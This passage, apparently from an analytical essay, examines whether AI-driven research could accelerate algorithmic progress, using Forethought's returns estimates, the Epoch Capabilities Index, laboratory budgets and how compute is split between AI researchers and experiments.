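Forethought tried to allow for fixed hardware in its forecast. It started with an estimate that software efficiency doubles about four times for each doubling of total research. It reduced this to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale, and finally to 1.2 to account for ideas running out. Any value above 1 means progress accelerates, at least at first. Forethought estimates a probability of about 60 per cent that a software loop would compress more than three years of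 AI progress into one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten.

The reduction from 3 to 1.7 is based on image-recognition models, whose measured efficiency doubled every 16 months rather than every nine at a fixed level of performance. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from Gundlach's team that efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Using the gap between those two rates instead would lower Forethought's final estimate to about 0.9, so progress would slow rather than accelerate. The forecast also assumes a compute elasticity of exactly 1. In its earlier paper, which allowed for lower values, Forethought put the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent.

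### How much must a better model speed up research?

Cunningham and colleagues do not need to know the elasticity. They ask how much a better model would have to raise research productivity for progress to accelerate, and compare this with the gains laboratories report. A shortage of chips for experiments would make those gains smaller.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Among past models, each extra ECI point has come with about 15 per cent more training compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so a point also corresponds to algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient.

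They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year. On that trend, a laboratory whose algorithms improve by 15 per cent needs about 15 per cent more research effort to keep improving at the same rate, because the next improvements are harder to find. Without growth in outside inputs, progress accelerates if the resulting model raises research productivity by more than 15 per cent and slows if it raises it by less.

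Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since claimed a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point:

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

To reach the threshold, the gain would have had to be roughly tenfold.

The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and the staff reported it for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also covers only people's work, while research effort includes compute. If people's work accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in it adds only about 3 per cent for each point.

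The recent rate could also be higher than the average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, so the rate for the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average is.

The threshold is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table shows the threshold under other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, assuming that research effort still triples each year.

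| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training, small scale) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pre-training, frontier scale) | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of model development) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all of model development) | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough. At the lowest estimate, which may be the most relevant if progress must come from small experiments, it would fall far short. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding what laboratories should measure than for determining whether acceleration has begun.

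### Buying more chips with the proceeds

A software loop that can't sustain itself on fixed hardware might still continue if better models bring in money for more chips. A laboratory can use the new chips to train larger models, run experiments or run more AI researchers. Training larger models raises capabilities even without better algorithms.

At 9 per cent per ECI point, the algorithmic loop has about 60 per cent of the required strength. Cunningham and colleagues' formula for the wider model gives a rough estimate that each extra ECI point would have to raise the laboratory's budget by only about 4 per cent to make up the shortfall, if compute is two-thirds of research effort and chip prices stay the same.

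OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If a laboratory's budget tripled while its models gained 16 points, the budget would have grown by about 7 per cent per point, compounded.

But not all of that growth comes from better models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models, and earned only $4.5 billion. Investors who expected future profits paid for much of the rest, and they could change their minds even if the models kept improving.

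The calculation also assumes that chips are available to buy. If every laboratory has more money but the supply of chips is fixed, much of that money goes into higher prices. The revenue loop is therefore slower than the software loop, and in the short run it does little to relieve a shortage of compute for experiments.

### Sharing chips between thinking and testing

A laboratory can relieve that shortage sooner by moving chips from other uses, but AI researchers need chips too. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it can't keep growing at that rate for long.

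The increase shows that OpenAI found coding agents worth the chips they used. It doesn't show that thinking can replace experiments, because the agents were probably doing work that people used to do. They may also have written code for more experiments, which would increase the demand for chips.

The share will be more informative when AI does nearly all of the thinking. If a laboratory divides its chips so as to get the most research done, the ratio of chips running AI researchers to chips running experiments is proportional to

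$$a^{\sigma-1}$$

where $a$ is the amount of thinking that each chip provides. Suppose the laboratory starts with an even split, and better algorithms then make each chip provide a hundred times as much thinking. At an elasticity of 2, it should move 99 per cent of its research chips to AI researchers, because thinking has become such a cheap substitute for testing. At 0.7, it should leave only 20 per cent with them and use the rest for experiments, which would give it 60 per cent more experimental compute without a single new chip.
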